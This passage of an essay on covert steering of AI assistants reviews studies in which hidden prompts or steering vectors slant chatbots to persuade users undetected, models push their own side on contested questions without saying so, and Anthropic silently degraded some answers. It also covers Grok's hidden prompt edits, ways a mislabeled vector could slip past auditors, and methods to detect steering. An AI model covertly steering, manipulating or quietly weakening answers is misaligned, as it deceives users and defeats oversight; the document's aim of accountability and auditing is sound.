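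Small shifts are especially hard to notice. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a certain chain in 25% of its answers about hotels, and a vector adds 0.25 to the log odds. The rate rises to 30%. Someone who asks ten times can expect three recommendations instead of 2.5. If they get four, the odds that someone is steering the assistant go up by a factor of only

(0.30 / 0.25)⁴ × (0.70 / 0.75)⁶ ≈ 1.4

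Even this assumes that the user knows the normal rate, which users don't. Over a million answers, meanwhile, the chain gains 50,000 recommendations.

### What steering changes in a model

The clearest figures on opinions come from Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*. They made models choose a side on contested questions, then had a user who stated an opinion ask for help thinking through the same questions. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that backed the side chosen by the model being scored.

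The researchers could steer three of the models because those had open weights. They made a difference-of-means vector from cases where the model's chosen side matched the request and cases where it didn't, and pushed each model away from its own side. Qwen3.8-27B's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its advice changed sides. A random vector of the same strength had almost no effect. Ministral 14B also reversed, though the strongest setting garbled about half of its replies. At half that strength, 96% of its replies stayed usable and still moved in the same direction. The third model, Muse Glimmer 30B, moved much less.

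That vector represented disagreement with the user, not a party or a product. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested political slant more directly. Changing the outputs of selected attention heads shifted models' political leanings in several languages.

Steering can also change what a model recommends. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built vectors for preferences such as cost and ambiance. A chatbot might suggest Olive Garden for dinner when steered toward "budget" and a Michelin-starred restaurant when steered toward "luxury". In a study with 14 people, steered chatbots matched participants' tastes better than one that relied on prompts alone. One version adjusted the steering during the conversation based on how dissatisfied the user's messages sounded, and showed the user the resulting setting. If similar software hid that setting and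 used a sponsor's preferences instead of the user's, the sponsor could influence users without their knowledge.

A vector can also change features of the text that nobody meant to change. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models toward or away from 11 behaviors, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards, and compared 15 features of the writing with and without steering. The change was statistically significant in 424 of the 495 tests (86%). Ambiguity rose in 94% of the tests and contradiction in 91%. Steered answers offered less evidence for their claims in 49% of the tests and more in 33%.

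With thousands of answers, even small changes can be statistically significant, and the language model that scored the features agreed only moderately with a human reader. Still, an operator who wanted only to favor a product might also give users vaguer and less well-supported answers without realizing it. Adding a second vector corrected a chosen feature in 78% of the cases tried, but someone first has to notice which feature changed.

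### How far slanted models move people

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions from a writing assistant, a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shift was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

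Few participants noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed. People are therefore least likely to suspect a biased assistant when it pushes them further in a direction they already favor.

A larger follow-up with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift, and again most people were unaware of it. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, even people who used none of the suggested text moved toward the assistant's position.

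In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested decisions as well as opinions. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's remaining funds among four services, submit the plan to a chatbot for feedback, and then revise it. Hidden text in front of each message made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats moved an average of 5.7% of the money out of education and 5.5% into services for veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved 6.6% out of public safety and 5.0% into education. The researchers measured these shifts immediately after the conversations, which averaged about five exchanges, and can't say whether the shifts lasted.

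Shopping produced the largest effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Because the researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored, shoppers who ignored the promotion should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Anything above that reflects the promotion, not the quality of the books.

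| How the shopper chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

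The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. Secrecy also reduced sales of sponsored books compared with the open chatbot, but these books still sold at twice the rate expected by chance.

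The table also suggests that, to get near 61%, a vector would have to make the model argue well for the product. If it only made the product more likely to come up, the effect might resemble that of the neutral chatbot, which hardly changed what people chose. A written instruction can specify good arguments directly, while a vector tends to be better at strengthening a general tendency. Steered arguments could be weaker still if they lose supporting evidence, as Adarsh and colleagues often observed. The effects of prompted persuasion are therefore closer to an upper estimate for steering than to a prediction.

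### Whether a warning helps

Most of the experiments give little support to the idea that people can discount a slant once they know about it. If they could, a simple notice would solve much of the problem. About 54% of Fisher and colleagues' participants who used a biased chatbot recognized the bias, and they seemed to be swayed as much as those who didn't. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the groups were small.

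The follow-up on writing assistants assigned warnings at random, some before the task and some after. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". In the shopping experiment, the share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a true drop of up to about 12 points, so they may have had some effect.

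A study of flattery found a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot whose hidden prompt told it to treat their behavior as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

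The title states this more strongly than the results justify. The researchers decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The two versions of the warning produced improvements of 0.08 and 0.09 on the measure of how right people thought they were, with margins of error that reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Showing users a chatbot's hidden instructions clearly reduced its influence in one experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had hidden instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that identified the chatbot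 as AI. When participants also read the chatbot's actual instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Those who read the instructions learned which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of these mattered most. Everyone had also read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the instructions had an effect beyond that hint.

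This explanation doesn't fit every result. The "Sponsored" labels marked exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, yet more than half of the shoppers still chose one. Shoppers may reasonably not care who sponsors a good novel, but people may feel deceived if they learn that a model was ordered to conceal a political aim. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices.

The successful disclosure quoted the instructions. With a steering vector, the operator would instead have to describe the purpose in its own words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure written by the company responsible can mislead, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

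### Opinions that models don't disclose

Models can also influence users when no operator has asked them to. Pradhan and colleagues tested this with 220 questions that have no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and the authority of AI. The only system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

Each of six models first chose a side. In new conversations, the researchers then asked it to argue for a given side, to help with a question somebody had asked the user, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally. In the last two cases, the user leaned toward one side in some conversations and toward the other in the rest. For each question this gives two scores, s₁ when the user leaned toward the model's side and s₂ when the user leaned against it. Two quantities summarize them:

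own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user's influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Grok 4.6, for instance, rejected large-scale cancellation of student debt whether the user favored or opposed it. Both replies scored +4, so the model's own influence was 4 and the user's was 0. A model that always agreed with the user would score +4 and −4, so its own influence would be 0 and the user's would be 4.

All six models argued for either side almost equally well when asked to. They differed much more when the user wanted help thinking through a policy question. Ministral mostly followed the user, whose influence was 3.04, compared with 0.30 for the model's own. For Grok, the user's influence was 1.41 and the model's own was 1.52. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse reached no verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies. All the models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

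The models seldom presented these views as their own, doing so in 8% of replies about somebody else's question and 15% of replies to users who faced the decision themselves. They gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the model's chosen side, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't state any view as its own. Sonnet stated its own view in 42% of its critical replies and Muse in none, so training can evidently produce more openness than most of these models showed.

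Some of the undisclosed opinions were obvious. Grok began one reply with "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale." A user can see that the assistant disagrees, even though it doesn't say "in my view". The 85% figure therefore combines blunt disagreement with subtler cases, such as Sonnet offering to "pressure-test" a user's view while steadily favoring the other side. The "chosen side" is only what the model picks when it has to choose, which may not be a belief. Language models did all the scoring. Every user in the test stated an opinion, so the results may differ for people who don't have one.

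### Covert use on the public

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without telling them. They posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

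*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments. About 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, and some of the accounts posed as trauma counselors or survivors. The system guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the replies to them. A small team was able to combine personal targeting with secrecy for months, but it used instructions to several models and one fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, not steering vectors.

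The steering in Golden Gate Claude was disclosed, and the covert sponsorship that Camargo warns of is hypothetical. This is only mildly reassuring, because covert steering would be hard to expose.

### A vector compared with a hidden prompt and fine-tuning

Experiments on people show that an operator can already influence users covertly with a hidden prompt, so a steering vector isn't necessary. A prompt can also contain detailed conditions, such as promoting a hotel only to business travelers.

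Hidden prompts can leak, and what the user writes can also weaken their influence. Jakesch and colleagues found that when participants argued strongly against the side assigned to GPT-3, its suggestions began to follow the participants' views, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction.

Fine-tuning is less flexible, because giving different people different slants would require separate sets of weights. LoRA makes this easier by letting a server switch between small sets of added weights, but someone still has to train each one. Fine-tuning can also fail to produce the intended slant. Jakesch and colleagues tried it before settling on prompts, and the resulting models didn't consistently express the opinion they wanted.

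| | Hidden prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the slant for one user or message | Edit the text | Load other weights | Change the coefficient or vector |
| Instruction text that could leak | Yes | No | No |
| Access needed | Any text interface | Weights or a training service | The model's internals |
| Detailed conditions | Handles them well | Needs examples of each | Handles them poorly by itself |

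Steering can thus be adjusted as flexibly as a prompt, but like fine-tuning, it adds no text to the context window. It can also respond to the model's internal state. In one test, Pradhan and colleagues used a classifier that read the model's activations to predict whether it disagreed with the user, then steered only when the classifier predicted disagreement. They wanted to keep the model's own opinion out of its advice, and this worked about as well as steering based on the model's known choices. An operator with other motives could use the same method to slant answers only when the slant was likely to matter.

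Selective use would also make the influence harder to establish. If only some users got slanted answers, and only in some conversations, two people who compared answers might attribute the difference to ordinary variation in the model's output. Someone who tested the assistant from a new account might never encounter the slant.

### The objection that all training influences users

Defenders of undisclosed steering could argue that it isn't special, since training already gives every model opinions that its users never agreed to. The evidence partly supports them. Even Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to favor. There may be no neutral assistant to compare a slanted one with, and a ban on all influence would exclude every model.

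But a slant that comes from training reaches everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can study it. Pradhan and colleagues compared six models just by asking them ordinary questions. They could not have measured a steering vector that a provider applied only to other customers.

The operator's purpose matters too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost half of its effect when people learned its purpose, which means that much of its success depended on their not knowing. This suggests testing any form of control by asking whether users would give the answer less weight if they knew about it. A vector that shortens recipes would probably pass, while one that favors a sponsor's cookware might not. The same test applies to training, because a developer who deliberately trained a model to favor a sponsor without disclosing it would be doing much the same thing as one who used a vector.

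Flattery is a harder case. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants trusted the chatbot less after a warning, but the chatbot still seems to have influenced them about as much. If people can't discount an influence even when they know about it, disclosure alone won't protect them, and the operator has to decide whether to use that influence at all.

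## What is lost when control leaves no readable record

A company that slants its assistant's answers is easier to hold to account if it did so in writing. Anyone who obtains a system prompt can read it without special tools, compare it with earlier versions, publish it, quote it in a complaint, and check it against what the company said about its product. Two scandals over the chatbot Grok in 2025 show how useful this is. A third case, at Anthropic in 2026, involved a hidden control that may have used steering vectors.

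### Grok in February 2025

Elon Musk described Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Soon after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. Al-Sibai reports in *Get Grokked* that Grok's response showed an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

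Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, publicly confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed it. In a post reproduced by Latin Times, he wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", and explained that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok.

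The line named two people, so nobody had to infer the bias from a large sample of answers. The line plainly contradicted Musk's description of the product, and xAI could hardly blame the training data. But the text did not show who was responsible, and the story about the employee rests on Babuschkin's word.

### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours afterward, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* calls the change in Grok's opinions "impossible to ignore".

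*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok said its prompt told it to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated queries. The article warns that Grok's account is not reliable, because language models make things up. xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, mentioned only "a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't name the person responsible or disclose the details of the change, so the only account of its wording comes from Grok.

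xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process. It promised extra checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that stores files along with the history of every edit. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* calls this a first for a frontier AI company, but TechYes lists Anthropic as another company that had made its prompts public.

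In July, users accused Grok of tilting to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that they linked this to a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Because the instruction was published, researchers can test whether it caused the shift by deleting it and comparing the answers.

Even written prompts can leave the cause of a model's output unclear. After the May incident, Grok cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this.

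### The same changes made with a vector

Suppose someone at xAI had used a steering vector in each case.

| Step | With written instructions | With a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Reviewers could read the change, though they missed one and someone bypassed them for the other | Reviewers would have to run tests to learn what the numbers do |
| Noticing strange answers | One pointed question in February, a flood of odd replies in May | As likely for a blatant effect, much less likely for a subtle one |
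| Asking the model | It revealed the line in February and gave an unconfirmed account in May | It has no line to quote and might deny the change or invent a reason |
| Confirming the change | xAI could confirm or deny an exact sentence | xAI would have to describe the vector's purpose in its own words |
| Undoing the change | Delete the line | Set the steering coefficient to zero |
| Publishing the control | Anyone can read every version | The numbers mean little without the model |

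The May change would have come to light even if it had been made with a concept vector. A strong concept vector forces one subject into every conversation, as Golden Gate Claude demonstrated, so users would have complained just as quickly.

The February change might have stayed hidden if xAI had used a steering vector. A rule about how to treat certain claims in search results is difficult to put into a vector, but a cruder vector could make Musk's name less likely in answers about disinformation. The user would then have seen a list without Musk and found no instruction explaining his absence. xAI could have said that the omission came from training, and outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute this. A readable record therefore matters most for subtle changes, which people are unlikely to notice from the answers alone.

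### A hidden safeguard at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards for dangerous subjects. When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice. Willison (2026) preserves the original wording of the model's system card, a document of safety disclosures. Under that wording, the safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models would "not be visible to the user" and would limit the model "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

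The phrase "such as" leaves open which methods Anthropic used. The revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the original safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Even so, this case is much closer to covert steering by a major provider than the hypothetical cases discussed so far.

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in one paragraph of a 319-page document and left them out of the launch announcement. Researchers found the paragraph within hours and protested. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologized the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to a weaker model. People who use Claude's apps now see which model answered, and software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason.

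The protest began because of Anthropic's own paragraph, not because users had noticed poor answers, and they might never have noticed them. A reader commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after the release, that they had since encountered the visible version of the safeguards while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said the weaker model's work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

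The essay also gives the best argument for silent safeguards. Some programs search for ways around a safeguard by trying many prompts and learning from each visible refusal, and they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But the essay points out that this would apply equally to cybersecurity, where Anthropic chose visible safeguards. Silence also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, because they don't know that a safeguard affected them, and the company could widen the safeguard's scope without outsiders noticing. Openness has a drawback too. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new safeguards.

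Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The safeguard overrode that aim while the model was running, without changing the aim itself. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies can hide such overrides more easily than changes to training, because they can apply and withdraw them quickly and limit them to a small group or even one person. A government could also pressure a company with this ability to use it.

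The episode seems to have left lasting suspicion. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), Anthropic had to answer viral claims in November that Claude was hobbling people's AI projects. It denied having trained Claude to do this but acknowledged the hidden limits in June. Users have no record of their own to check the denial against.

### What a provider can record

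A provider that wants to be accountable can easily store every version of a steering vector, along with its date and the name of whoever approved it. A vector for Llama-3-8B takes up only about 8 kilobytes, whereas full fine-tuning can change all 8 billion weights, or about 16 gigabytes.

A developer can publish a hash of each steering vector, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the vector changes. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it is the same vector.

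Switching a steering vector off restores the original model exactly, so an auditor can ask the model the same question with and without it. With fine-tuned weights, this comparison requires a copy of the original weights, and the changes may affect every layer. A vector is therefore easier to inspect than most fine-tuning. But a provider can store, fingerprint and remove a system prompt as easily as a vector, and people can also read the prompt.

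To confirm that the server used the fingerprinted vector and nothing else, the auditor needs the residual stream from just before and just after the steering, since the fingerprint alone doesn't prove either. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate for recommending a sponsor, and the log lists the vector (0, 1, 0) with a coefficient of 3. If the stream was (2, 1, 0) before steering and (2, 4, 0.6) after it, the total change is (0, 3, 0.6). Subtracting the logged (0, 3, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0.6), an unrecorded addition to the sponsor coordinate. The auditor still has to trust the software that measures the stream, which normally belongs to the provider.

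The log also has to cover individual requests, because server software can change the vector or coefficient for a single one. If a control affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor who picks 1,000 at random has a 74% chance (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no affected request. The provider should therefore mark all steered requests so that auditors can search for them.

### How far a vector's meaning can be read

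Even a complete log may give an auditor only a steering vector of 4,096 numbers and a label such as "formal tone". One way to check the label is to see which words the vector promotes by applying the logit lens to it alone, which means scoring each token by the dot product of its output vector with the steering vector. If the output vector is (0.1, 0.9) for "sincerely" and (0.9, 0.1) for "hey", the steering vector (0, 1) gives "sincerely" a score of 0.9 and "hey" a score of 0.1, which fits the label because the more formal word scores higher.

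Interpreting a vector by its nearest words works best for vectors added near the end of the network. Later layers can transform a vector added in the middle, so its nearest words may have little to do with its effect. Some behaviors also have no typical vocabulary. For example, an assistant that gives in whenever a user hesitates may use the same words as one that doesn't.

Sparse autoencoders offer a second way to check the label. The auditor approximates the vector as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features plus a remainder:

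v ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + remainder

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a guess based on examples. It may not predict what happens when someone turns the feature up. For example, turning up the feature for slurs also made Claude condemn them. The part of a steering vector that the autoencoder's features don't capture has no name, and it may be large, because the autoencoder learned from ordinary activations rather than steering vectors.

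A label can also be mostly accurate and still mislead. Suppose a vector labeled "formality" is f + 0.3s, where f is a unit vector for formality and s is a perpendicular unit vector that favors a sponsor. Its cosine similarity to f is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, so an auditor who compares it with a known formality vector might approve it. Steering with a coefficient of 3 adds 0.9 in the direction of s. If this raises the log odds of recommending the sponsor by 0.9, an assistant that recommended it 25% of the time will do so 45% of the time.

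The most direct check is for the auditor to ask a fixed set of questions with the vector on and off and compare the answers. This would expose the mixture if some questions concerned the sponsor's products. But the results hold only for the questions, strength and model tested. When Bo and colleagues varied the strength of preference vectors in five small models, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the strength only within a certain range, and the text deteriorated outside it. The range was narrower for some models than for others.

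Their one-word labels also leave out a lot. The "culture" vector ran from Asian to American, and they measured its effect with reviews of Asian and American food. They built the vectors from answers GPT-4o wrote for opposite kinds of user, so "luxury" meant whatever GPT-4o associated with it. The preferences also overlapped, so changing one could affect another. An auditor would learn more from the training examples than from the labels.

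### Controls that users set themselves

Bo and colleagues' study also gives examples of disclosed steering. The 14 participants first stated their preferences, such as how much they leaned toward budget or luxury, and then tried three steered chatbots based on Gemma-2-9B. One had a slider from −100 to 100. Another asked them to choose from pairs of answers written at different steering strengths and moved the setting toward their choices. The third inferred the setting from their messages and displayed it, for example as "35% budget".

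| How the chatbot got the setting | Setting on the side the participant had stated | Average error, on a scale from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 points |
| Choices between answers | 86% | 41.4 points |
| Inference from messages | 57% | 50.1 points |

The inferred setting was on the correct side only slightly more often than chance. Participants could see the mistakes because the setting was displayed, but they couldn't correct them directly. One participant wanted to be able to stop a false inference "in its tracks". Another found the percentages overwhelming and ignored them. Showing users a number is therefore weak disclosure unless they understand it and can change it.

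The slider matched people's stated preferences best, but a participant doubted that a label's effect on the model would match what users took it to mean. Choosing between sample answers avoids that problem, but it wrongly placed one man well toward the budget end, and he then kept asking for diamond studs and designer brands. The model could still respond to these requests because the researchers had deliberately chosen one that followed written requests while steered.

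Six participants were most likely to use the slider again, five the inferred setting and three the paired choices. With so few people and about five minutes per task, the study can't settle which design is best. But it shows that the operator can tell users that steering exists and let them control it, at least for simple preferences. The operator must still be honest, since an interface could display one setting while the server applied another.

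### What the rules require

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is broad enough to cover steering vectors, though the Act doesn't mention them. It bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies when the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers the effect as well as the aim, so an operator can't escape it just by denying any intention to distort behavior.

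The harm requirement excludes much of the influence described in the previous section. Using a vector to persuade someone to choose a sponsored novel would probably be legal under Article 5, while using one to push people into ruinous investments might not be. The authorities would also have to show what the operator did, which is harder without a written instruction.

Article 50's transparency rules require providers to design their systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. The article also sets rules for labeling AI-generated content. An assistant that identifies itself as AI can meet the first requirement without revealing its system prompt or any vector. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling a chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence.

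In the United States, the most relevant federal rules apply to AI models that government agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry out an executive order on political neutrality. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". Because the rule covers outputs, a hidden vector that favored a party would break it just as a hidden prompt would.

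Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary card about the model, guides for users and a way to report biased answers, but these are less likely to reveal such a vector. Agencies can also request "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model". A vector is not natural language, so a vendor could answer this request fully without mentioning the vector.

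Other optional requests come closer to covering steering. An agency can ask about actions that affect the factual accuracy of outputs and about changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose "additional controls" that modify the model's output. Vought's examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters, and a steering vector would fit among them. But this request doesn't apply to a developer that steers its own model. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and vendors could argue that steering vectors are equally sensitive.

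The guidance doesn't stop an agency from asking vendors specifically about steering, and the agency can make payment conditional on an answer. Lawfare criticizes the guidance for giving vendors flexibility about what to provide and letting them evaluate themselves. The guidance excludes national security systems, gives ordinary users of commercial chatbots no right to information, and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

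Companies that publish their system prompts do so voluntarily. xAI's promise in May 2025 was about changes to the prompt, so a company could keep such a promise while steering the model in ways that never appear in the published text. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one the server uses.

### A proposal for adequate disclosure

None of these rules specifies what a company should disclose about steering. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, which would give employees a clear reason to speak up if they saw one. It also proposes a "system spec", which would describe the behavior of the whole deployed system and not just the trained model. The following proposal, which is not an existing standard, builds on both ideas. A provider would disclose:

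- **Purpose:** what the steering is meant to change, who asked for it and who benefits.
- **Scope:** which users, topics and requests it affects, including any classifier that switches it on.
- **Effects:** answers to a fixed set of questions with the steering on and off, including questions unrelated to its purpose.
- **Technical record:** the vector, its fingerprint, the layer and tokens where the software adds it, the coefficient, the model version and the examples used to make it.
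- **History:** the date of each change, the reason for it and the person who approved it.
- **User control:** whether users can switch it off and how they can report a mistake.
- **Completeness:** a binding statement that no other steering is in use.

Users don't need all of this in the chat window. For a travel assistant, the notice might read, "We adjust this assistant to recommend Hotel X more often. Hotel X pays us. You can turn this off in settings." The purpose, scope and test results would be public. The vector could go only to an auditor, because publishing it would let competitors copy it. The public fingerprint would stop the provider from quietly substituting another file.

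A general notice would be enough for a constant, harmless setting such as a formal tone. Steering that favors a sponsor or deliberately weakens an answer should come with a notice on the answer itself. Anthropic's original safeguard would have failed this rule even if every user had read the system card, because users still couldn't have told which answers it affected. Attackers would learn something from such notices, but Anthropic already accepts this for cybersecurity and biology.

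The provider's statement that its list of vectors is complete is the hardest part to check. An auditor can test every vector on the list, but finding one the provider left out requires either trustworthy measurements from inside the server or evidence from the model's answers.

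## Detecting hidden steering from outside

An auditor who doesn't trust a provider's list of steering vectors can look for unlisted ones by comparing the model users get with a version that has none. The auditor can often show from the answers alone that the two differ, but can rarely show that a vector is the reason. An auditor with access to the activations can determine the cause, as long as the provider can't falsify what the auditor sees.

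### How many answers it takes

Suppose a clean model names a certain brand in 10% of its answers about running shoes, and a steered one names it in 15%. The auditor asks each model n questions and counts the answers that name the brand. A standard formula gives the number needed:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 15% and 10%, n is 686 answers from each model.

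Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples n, because the difference is squared in the denominator. If the provider steers only some users and the auditor samples users at random, the difference shrinks in proportion to the share of users steered.

| Share of users steered from 10% to 15% | Average rate across users | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 686 |
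| Half | 12.5% | About 2,500 |
| One in five | 11% | About 14,800 |
| One in 100 | 10.05% | About 5.7 million |

These figures assume that every answer comes from a different, randomly chosen user. An auditor with a handful of accounts may not have any that are steered. If the provider steers one user in 100, the auditor needs 299 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one steered account. But an auditor who finds out which accounts to compare again needs only 686 answers from each group.

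The auditor may also not know which brand to count. Testing 20 brands, each with a 5% false alarm rate, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per brand keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises n to about 1,300.

The choice of questions can matter more than their number. Random questions would almost always have missed Anthropic's hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but questions about building frontier models would have had a much better chance of detecting them.

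### Comparing whole answers

Counting works only if the auditor knows what to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. They collect answers to the same prompts from both models and score each pair of answers by how many positions have the same token. Then they compute

D = (average score within set 1) + (average score within set 2) − 2 × (average score across sets)

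If the models are identical, answers match as often across the sets as within them, and D is close to 0. If pairs match at 20 positions within each set but at only 17 across them, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, a program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and counts how often D is at least as large.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught about three quarters of the altered models. The alterations were watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An alteration can therefore show up on unrelated subjects.

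In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where companies serve a model to customers. All of them offered Meta's Llama models, so the researchers used the published weights to generate reference answers. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, the detection rate was no better than the test's 5% false alarm rate. They also warn that differences in serving software can set off the test even when the model is the one advertised.

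### Watching for changes over time

An auditor without a clean copy can use the same model's earlier answers as the reference. This catches a vector that the provider adds later, but not one that was there from the start. Frequent checks also need to use few resources.

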